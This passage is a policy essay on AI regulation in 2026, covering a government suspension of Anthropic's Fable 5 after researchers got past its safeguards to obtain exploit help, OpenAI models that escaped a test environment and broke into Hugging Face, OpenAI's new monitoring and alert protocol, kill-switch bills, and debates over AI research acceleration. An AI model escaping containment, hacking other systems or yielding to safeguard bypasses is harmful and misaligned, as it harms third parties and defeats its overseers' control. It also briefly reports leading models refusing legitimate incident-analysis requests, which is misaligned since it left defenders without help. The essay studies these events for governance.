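The department used its power over exports. Export controls mostly restrict what leaves the country, such as weapons and advanced chips, but the law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. This was the first known use of that power against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign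 employees, and Kahn and Forlini report that the company cut off access for its whole staff.

Officials had acted on a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

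Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it objected that officials had acted on one narrow flaw and without a clear legal process. It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to such tricks, so applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

On June 26 the department allowed Mythos 5 back for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised to:

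- give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- report serious ways around those safeguards quickly
- supply staff and computing power for joint research
- help write a voluntary security standard for the industry

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* linked the department's decision to these security commitments. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, particularly regarding foreign users.

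### Was it good regulation?

The order showed that a government could stop a leading AI company. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Amodei had resisted, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. When the government ordered the withdrawal, the company complied the same evening.

The order is weaker evidence that governments will target their powers well. Officials were worried about a flaw in the safeguards, but they restricted access by nationality. An American criminal could still have exploited the flaw, and the order shut out a British bank's security team that was no threat to anyone. It dealt with the flaw only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans and had to shut out both.

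If Anthropic's tests are right, the flaw also gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was testing a complaint about its own product. But it says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions extraordinarily strong. Better-informed officials might have asked for the new filter and left the model running.

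The officials still have a reasonable defense. The three-day-old model was exceptionally good at hacking, and a serious company had reported that the model's safeguards could fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shutdown cost Anthropic and its customers $2 billion and that a serious failure would have caused $100 billion in damage. Stopping the model was then worthwhile if the chance of such a failure was above 2 percent (2 ÷ 100), and the officials couldn't have ruled out a chance that high on a Friday afternoon. A government careful enough to prevent a catastrophe will sometimes shut down a model that turns out to be harmless.

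The order would be harder to defend if its motive was political. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed specifically at Anthropic or was "extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release.

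In June the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests that dislike of Anthropic was not the whole explanation. OpenAI at first gave the model only to a small group of approved customers.

Officials improvised with an export law, much as the FDA used a labeling rule against Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937. An export law can block foreigners' access to a model, but it gives officials no standard for deciding whether the model is safe.

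### A review that companies can refuse

The administration's main alternative to such orders is voluntary review. In May, before either incident, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The June 2 order invited the whole industry to take part and gave the administration until August to create standard tests of security risks.

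A company can legally refuse a request to wait, but such requests carry more weight since June 12, when companies learned that the Commerce Department can turn off their best models. Kahn and Forlini report that the government denies running a licensing system in practice.

This arrangement gives officials some real influence, but companies can't easily tell what officials require. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, doubts that governments should intervene in releases but argues that if they do, companies need to know the standards in advance. Anthropic made a similar request. It proposed rating ways around safeguards by how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least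 the first of these.

The White House was also considering an industry-run standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had suggested a similar body, with participation voluntary at first and mandatory once the tests proved reliable. News of the White House's interest came the week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the disclosure can't have prompted the idea.

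### The week before OpenAI knew

The main part of the attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 8 to July 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own models were responsible, and it announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

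The political version of the objection depends on somebody noticing the harm and finding its cause. Both happened here, and OpenAI admitted its part within about a day of finding the evidence. But OpenAI didn't discover its involvement until a week after the attack had peaked, and by then the victim had already announced the attack. The delay did limited damage this time, but it would matter much more with a system that was trying to copy itself or gain control of something important.

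In Marius Hobbhahn's fictional scenario, the public forgot an AI's escape attempt as fast as an oil spill. Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in should be a wake-up call about loss of control. The public does not seem to have forgotten it, or at least was still worried two months later. In a September poll, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an essay by Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026), cites the poll and notes that it followed a summer of "rogue" AI incidents. Without a matching poll from before the summer, the September poll can't show how many people the incidents persuaded.

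On July 24 OpenAI promised a technical report on the attack but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It published its findings on August 26, 36 days after it first acknowledged the attack. It also asked METR and Redwood Research to study what the models had done, though no law required it to involve outsiders.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's own restrictions went further than anything the government required of it. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. At the time of publication, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it had put stronger barriers between its test environments and the internet.

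Before the break-in, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. It now requires monitoring for every evaluation and reinforcement-learning run that involves tool use by a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. Automated detectors pass signs of trouble to more powerful systems, which are meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

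OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A set of tests that occupies 1,000 chips therefore needs the equivalent of about 200 more for supervision. OpenAI agreed to this alignment tax without a law requiring it. The incentives version of the objection predicts this kind of response to a public embarrassment, since businesses won't trust a company with their data if its models break into other people's systems.

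However, OpenAI also slowed down because it had preliminary evidence that a future model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability, which would trigger its promise to halt development. On August 7 it concluded that Astra might have reached that level. It kept many tasks involving Astra paused and continued others under the strictest security rules. By December the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra. The company accepted a real delay, but whether it kept its promise depends on whether the possibility that Astra had reached the critical level was enough to trigger it, and on how good the new controls were.

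The government's voluntary review before release would not have covered the more capable model in the incident, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI talked to officials about GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards before making that model widely available on July 9, but the attack's main phase had already begun inside the company on July 8.

This is the problem of internal deployment, a company's use of a model in its own work before, or without, releasing it. Peter Wallich, who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation doesn't cover internal deployment and is "fundamentally limited" as a result. A company's most capable model is usually one it hasn't released yet. If that model is also the one most likely to escape control, rules about releases apply too late.

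### Bills in Congress

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites both incidents as reasons for the bill and calls the use of export law against Anthropic awkward. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the records.

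The power to order a shutdown would have done little good in July. The secretary can't order a company to stop an attack that nobody has traced to it, and OpenAI found the evidence a week after the attack peaked. The duty to report incidents and keep records might be more useful, particularly if it leads companies to improve their monitoring.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers models used only inside a company. Lieu's office says it addresses both incidents and future cases in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue", but the prototype in the July incident was for internal research only. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports a wider definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. That definition would cover a model being tested, if the rest of the law applied to it.

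Frazier and Klaassen object that the proposals for kill switches leave too much unclear, including who decides, what gets shut off and when this is justified. The June order is an example of the danger, since officials acted on a report about one narrow flaw and an entire model became unavailable to everyone. Officials might use a vague power to shut AI down too readily against companies the government dislikes, or not at all against one whose models the military depends on.

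The bill had not passed by August 6. Lieu told CNBC that Congress needed to pass it that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will have to start again in the next one. The delay already matters because, if the length of task that AI agents can finish doubles every four months, it grew by a factor of about 2.2 in the four and a half months between OpenAI's announcement and early December.

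In autumn, members of Congress put forward bills on liability for rogue agents and a draft that would let the commerce secretary block unsafe models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is far stricter. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal department for AI. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover existing AI. In November, Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban, covering AI that builds better AI.

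Casar had been pressing for AI regulation before the break-in, so his call for mandatory testing and disclosure right after it doesn't show that the incident led to the ban he proposed in September.

### Europe has the power but may lack the jurisdiction

The European Union already had the AI Act, which since August 2, 2026 has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million.

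The Commission got these powers 12 days after OpenAI's announcement, but the law had set that date in 2024. The duties for new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. That delay has drawn more attention but matters less for preventing a catastrophe, because those rules cover how businesses use AI, not whether its developers can control it.

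By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

These inquiries could test whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't, because the law exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the toughest AI law in force doesn't cover the kind of accident under inquiry. The Commission may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol than over the prototype, because Sol was on general release during most of the attack.

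### Promises and laws in early December

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general. The six companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

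On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing the date.

The accord moved the companies toward the independent inspection that Shah and others want. But each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. The auditors will also start before they have a common standard to apply, since the standards for internal controls are due only in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House has been considering whether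 to give the accord legal force, which would make much more difference than when the standards arrive.

Two American states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those internal risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and is largely similar. New York will require companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

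SB 53 therefore covers the kind of model that the federal review misses, but it requires little of companies. They write their own safety plans, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May. A loss of control is reportable under the law's definition only if it kills or injures someone, which excludes most break-ins. A separate category for models that deceive their developers might cover some of those.

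The threshold of 10^26 operations may also be too high. Kaplan wrote in December that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Lawmakers chose computing power because it was easy to measure and usually rose with capability, but companies are learning to build more capable models with less computing power.

| Measure | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Does it reach models used only inside a company? |
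|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | The six companies that signed | Possibly, but with no penalty |
| Federal model review | No | Companies that agree to take part | No, it concerns models due for release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Only if it passes | Developers of the most powerful systems | Unclear |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Only if it passes | Developers of advanced AI | Yes, since it would restrict development |
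| EU AI Act | Yes | Companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for large ones | Yes, through the companies' own risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Large developers | Yes, in much the same way |

No measure already in force requires a company to show an official that an internal model is safe before using it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July were worried about internal use, because the models that companies use to automate AI research may not be on sale.

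### China as an argument on both sides

People on both sides of these debates cited China. After the June order, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued that it would push Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home, weakening the lead the administration said it wanted. Ball found it absurd that the same administration would sell advanced chips to China while keeping Britons from using the best American models. Axios noted that China was getting closer to a model that could compete with Mythos, which makes every week an American model spends offline look more damaging.

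Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyze the break-in because leading American models kept refusing requests that looked too much like hacking. It could also run GLM-5.2 on its own computers and keep sensitive data in-house. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out the irony of an American company turning to a Chinese model for protection from an American one. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University concluded that the United States should support American open models that can compete with China's.

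Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models with strong hacking skills instead. He added that a government that takes such tools away from companies has to help defend those companies. Safety rules in general face this difficulty, because a safeguard that stops an attacker may also stop the person cleaning up after the attack.

Supporters of regulation also appealed to rivalry with other countries. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said the kill switch bill would let American AI accelerate, since companies that can stop their systems can use them in more demanding jobs. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said the United States needs the power to deactivate dangerous systems to keep its leadership in AI. Even the June order relied on this reasoning, because its legal basis was the danger of foreigners getting access.

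A government that fears a rival may still regulate AI, but the fear influences what kind of regulation it is willing to adopt. A government worried about China has good reason to keep foreigners away from its best models and to protect those models from theft. It has much less reason to make its own companies slow down, even though the danger of a misaligned system may require them to.

An agreement with China could ease the conflict. The two governments held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement limited how fast either country builds AI. In February 2026 the American delegation to an AI summit in India rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty,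 and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). That was before the summer's incidents, so it may not show how the administration would respond to a Chinese offer now.

Officials acted quickly after both incidents, but only the June order forced a company to do anything. Times in the table start from the day of Fable 5's release and the day of OpenAI's announcement.

| Event | Days to first official action | Type of action | Binding or voluntary |
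|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5, June 9 | 3 | Commerce Department order | Binding, lifted after 18 days |
| OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, July 21: United States | 2 | AI Kill Switch Act introduced | Binding only if it passes |
| The same announcement: European Union | At most about 86 | Reported questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | An inquiry under a binding law |

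## Does slow adoption give society time to adapt?

Laws that are slow to pass could still arrive in time if hospitals, banks and other institutions were also slow to adopt AI, as the slow-diffusion version of the objection predicts. The best-known case for this is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change most of the economy.

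### Why each stage takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor think people mistake invention, one stage of technological change, for the whole process. A new model is an invention, but it affects the world only after somebody turns it into a product, people use the product, and organizations change to take advantage of it. The software examples below come from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

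| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Shortages of computing power, and researchers who crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A model that usually works may still be too unreliable to sell |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | People have to change their habits and learn the risks |
| Institutional change | "Extreme personalization" of software | Companies must reorganize, and laws and professional norms must catch up |

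The last stage can take decades, as it did with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little from simply installing electric motors. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings around the production line and learned to hire, train and manage workers differently.

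Progress is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours because it could lose millions of games without hurting anyone. Self-driving cars also learn from experience, and as they improve, they can drive in more places and collect better data. But a driving mistake can kill somebody, so developers could expand testing only a little at a time, and the process took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old.

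Narayanan and Kapoor apply the slow-adoption argument to catastrophe by distinguishing capability from power. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. But an AI that can plan a brilliant military campaign is powerless until somebody connects it to an army. Most alignment researchers assume that very capable systems will end up with power and try to make sure those systems use it well, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on stopping them from getting it. If thousands of institutions each decide separately how much to entrust to AI, and each starts small, they should discover serious faults while AI still controls little.

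One of their examples is less reassuring than they suggest. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One reason was that the tool had learned from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a good sign of sepsis only because the doctor has already spotted it. The case shows that testing is hard, and people did find the fault. But they found it after hospitals had started using the tool, so caution about serious errors had not stopped hospitals from adopting a bad product.

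Narayanan and Kapoor argue against drastic measures to control superintelligent AI. They think such measures would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. As a review in the online law journal Jotwell points out, their argument isn't a reason to oppose laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

### What the adoption figures measure

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, no higher than before. Four years after ChatGPT's release,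 AI adoption looks much more like the gradual spread of electricity than a sudden transformation.

These surveys mostly count users. They may count a bakery whose owner asks a chatbot to word a sign the same as a bank that lets AI agents approve loans. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn about this, citing a study which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labor productivity by less than one percentage point.

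For safety, it would be more useful to know how often AI acts without a person's approval, and in what kind of work. Adoption could be slow by that measure even if every office worker used a chatbot. It could also be fast in a few companies, such as frontier AI companies, without changing the national average much, because each is one business among millions.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor now expect

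In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with the researcher Rishi Bommasani as they announced a new research nonprofit, STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They still think human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society.

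Kapoor and colleagues complain that people usually take either the technology or the obstacles seriously, but seldom both. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's harshest critics, expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Other people defend existing institutions as if they could stay as they are. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to survive and to reform. They describe alignment as one defense among many and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected.

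Expecting fast progress is less of a retreat than it may seem, because the 2025 essay already said that its argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. When readers came to favor the essay because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* called this strange, since the thesis had never depended on weak models.

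The larger change concerns recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said it might be possible but thought automation was more likely to increase gradually. Now the first question on their research agenda is how to measure progress toward it. They think most tests overstate progress because they use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier agents.

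The people who best explain why adoption is slow are optimistic about the delays but would also like to shorten some of them, and these views are in some tension. For example, they ask whether society can test new drugs faster, so that patients benefit sooner from what AI discovers. Faster testing may well be right for drugs, but the wish to shorten delays matters to readers who count on slow institutions for safety.

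### Dangers that need no wide adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". If they are right, the speed of adoption matters a lot. But some harms don't grow with the number of businesses that use AI.

A few users may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if adoption is slow. Suppose 100 million people have access to a model that could help design a virus, and one in ten million of them, or ten people, would like to release one. It makes no difference to those ten whether a quarter of businesses use AI or three quarters do. Kapoor and colleagues expect capable models to be widely available, so they can't rely on slow adoption to prevent this either, and they recommend defenses beyond the model itself.

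The other danger comes from internal deployment, as when OpenAI's models got out of a test in July and broke into Hugging Face. An AI company has reason to give its newest model access to code, chips and research that it would never give a customer. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, such a model could gain power inside one company while hospitals and banks are still deciding whether to try it.

They could answer that internal use is also a kind of deployment, with its own delays. But by their criteria those delays should be unusually short, because the inventor, seller and user are the same organization, the work happens on computers, and many mistakes result only in a failed experiment. In these respects, AI research is more like AlphaZero playing chess than like driving a car.

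OpenAI's own figures suggest that the company has adopted AI very quickly. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September the company said its agents did three days of work for every day its researchers did.

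### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Heavy use of AI doesn't prove faster progress. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR took no payment for the assessment.

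METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this estimate was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

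METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also involves tasks with clear answers, where Kapoor and colleagues would expect AI to look most capable.

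If METR is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but had no part in the study. Models improve both because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to account for half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, progress from better methods has to triple for the total to double:

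0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labor. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so that progress grows with the square root of labor. Tripling progress then takes nine times as much labor (3²). She allows for other assumptions and gets a range of about 4 to 9 times as much, then settles on roughly 10 because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12.

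Cotra stresses that the figure of 10 is very uncertain. If labor mattered more than experiments, with a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the 9 in the example would fall to about 4.8. People are also poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. Still, her reasoning explains why a mere doubling alarmed people who follow the subject closely.

According to OpenAI, its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the individual research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the rate covers delegated tasks, and researchers choose what to delegate. The rate could therefore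 rise because agents improve or because researchers learn which tasks to give them.

A 46 percent success rate also saves less time than it seems to. Suppose researchers hand over 100 three-hour tasks and spend half an hour checking each result. The agents save 138 hours of work, but the checking takes 50, so the net gain is 88 hours out of 300. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) similarly said in September that overall progress probably won't keep up with the company's figures for code and experiments, and that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. It also said the company was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

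By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's AI research, although AI has automated some parts of it. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and Google DeepMind credited Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and investment.

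AI could write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. Suppose coding takes 30 percent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project still takes 73 percent as long as before (70 + 3), so it is only about 1.4 times faster. If researchers spend the rest of the time waiting for chips, even instant coding would save only 30 percent.

The companies may also differ in how well they use AI and how they measure progress. But a month after the Argon report, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with the report, unless a lot changed in a few weeks or he was using the term more loosely.

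Some of the acceleration has other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed the speedup to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR also thinks that factors other than AI's help probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

There is good evidence that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, though the size of the effect is unclear, and the evidence for the industry as a whole is mixed. The speed-up surprised some experts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naive extrapolations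 often fail, and METR could have missed a bottleneck or found one it couldn't publish.

None of this necessarily makes hospitals adopt AI faster, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds for harms that depend on adoption. It is much less reassuring about a model that its developer uses internally. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, a law that takes two years to pass arrives after what would once have been almost four years of progress.

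### Using the time well

Delay is useful only if people use the time to adapt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm done by an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. Society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them so that they do less damage, or remedy the damage afterward.

| | A criminal uses AI to attack a hospital | A misaligned model tries to escape from its developer |
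|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Prosecute attackers so that fewer people try | Keep AI out of jobs where it could seize power |
| Defend | Fix the hospital's software | Monitor the model and secure the systems it might break into |
| Remedy | Restore the patient records from backups | Shut down the escaped copies, if people still can |

The last row shows why adaptation suits some dangers better than others. A hospital can recover from a bad week, but there may be no remedy after a loss of control, so society would have to rely on the measures in the first two rows.

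Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments can't keep a dangerous capability from spreading for long without very intrusive controls, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. But the first developers need so much money and computing power that others take a while to catch up. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use it to build defenses.

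If cost is the only obstacle, the length of the buffer in years is

T = log(C₀ / C₁) / log(k),

where C₀ is what the capability costs at first, C₁ is what many groups can afford, and *k* is the factor by which the cost falls each year. Take a capability that costs $1 billion at first and becomes widely available at $10 million. If the cost falls tenfold every year, the buffer is two years. If AI research makes the cost fall twice as fast, which means a hundredfold every year, the buffer is one year. A thief who steals the model's weights can end it overnight.

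The buffer protects people against misuse by outsiders, who have to wait for the capability to reach them, but not against a misaligned model, which the developer has from the first day. Defenses built during the buffer may still help against such a model, since an internet with fewer security flaws is harder for both criminals and an escaped AI to exploit.

### A test on software flaws

Software security was a test of these ideas in 2026. AI became very good at finding flaws, defenders got some of the best models first, and everyone agreed that the remedy was to fix the flaws before attackers could use them.

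People had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Large companies could partly keep up with fixing them. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

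Fixing them was much slower elsewhere. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, about 4 percent of the total, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The true share may be higher, since a maintainer can fix a flaw without anybody updating the ledger. But a fix also has to reach every computer that runs the software, and the ledger can't show how many have installed it.

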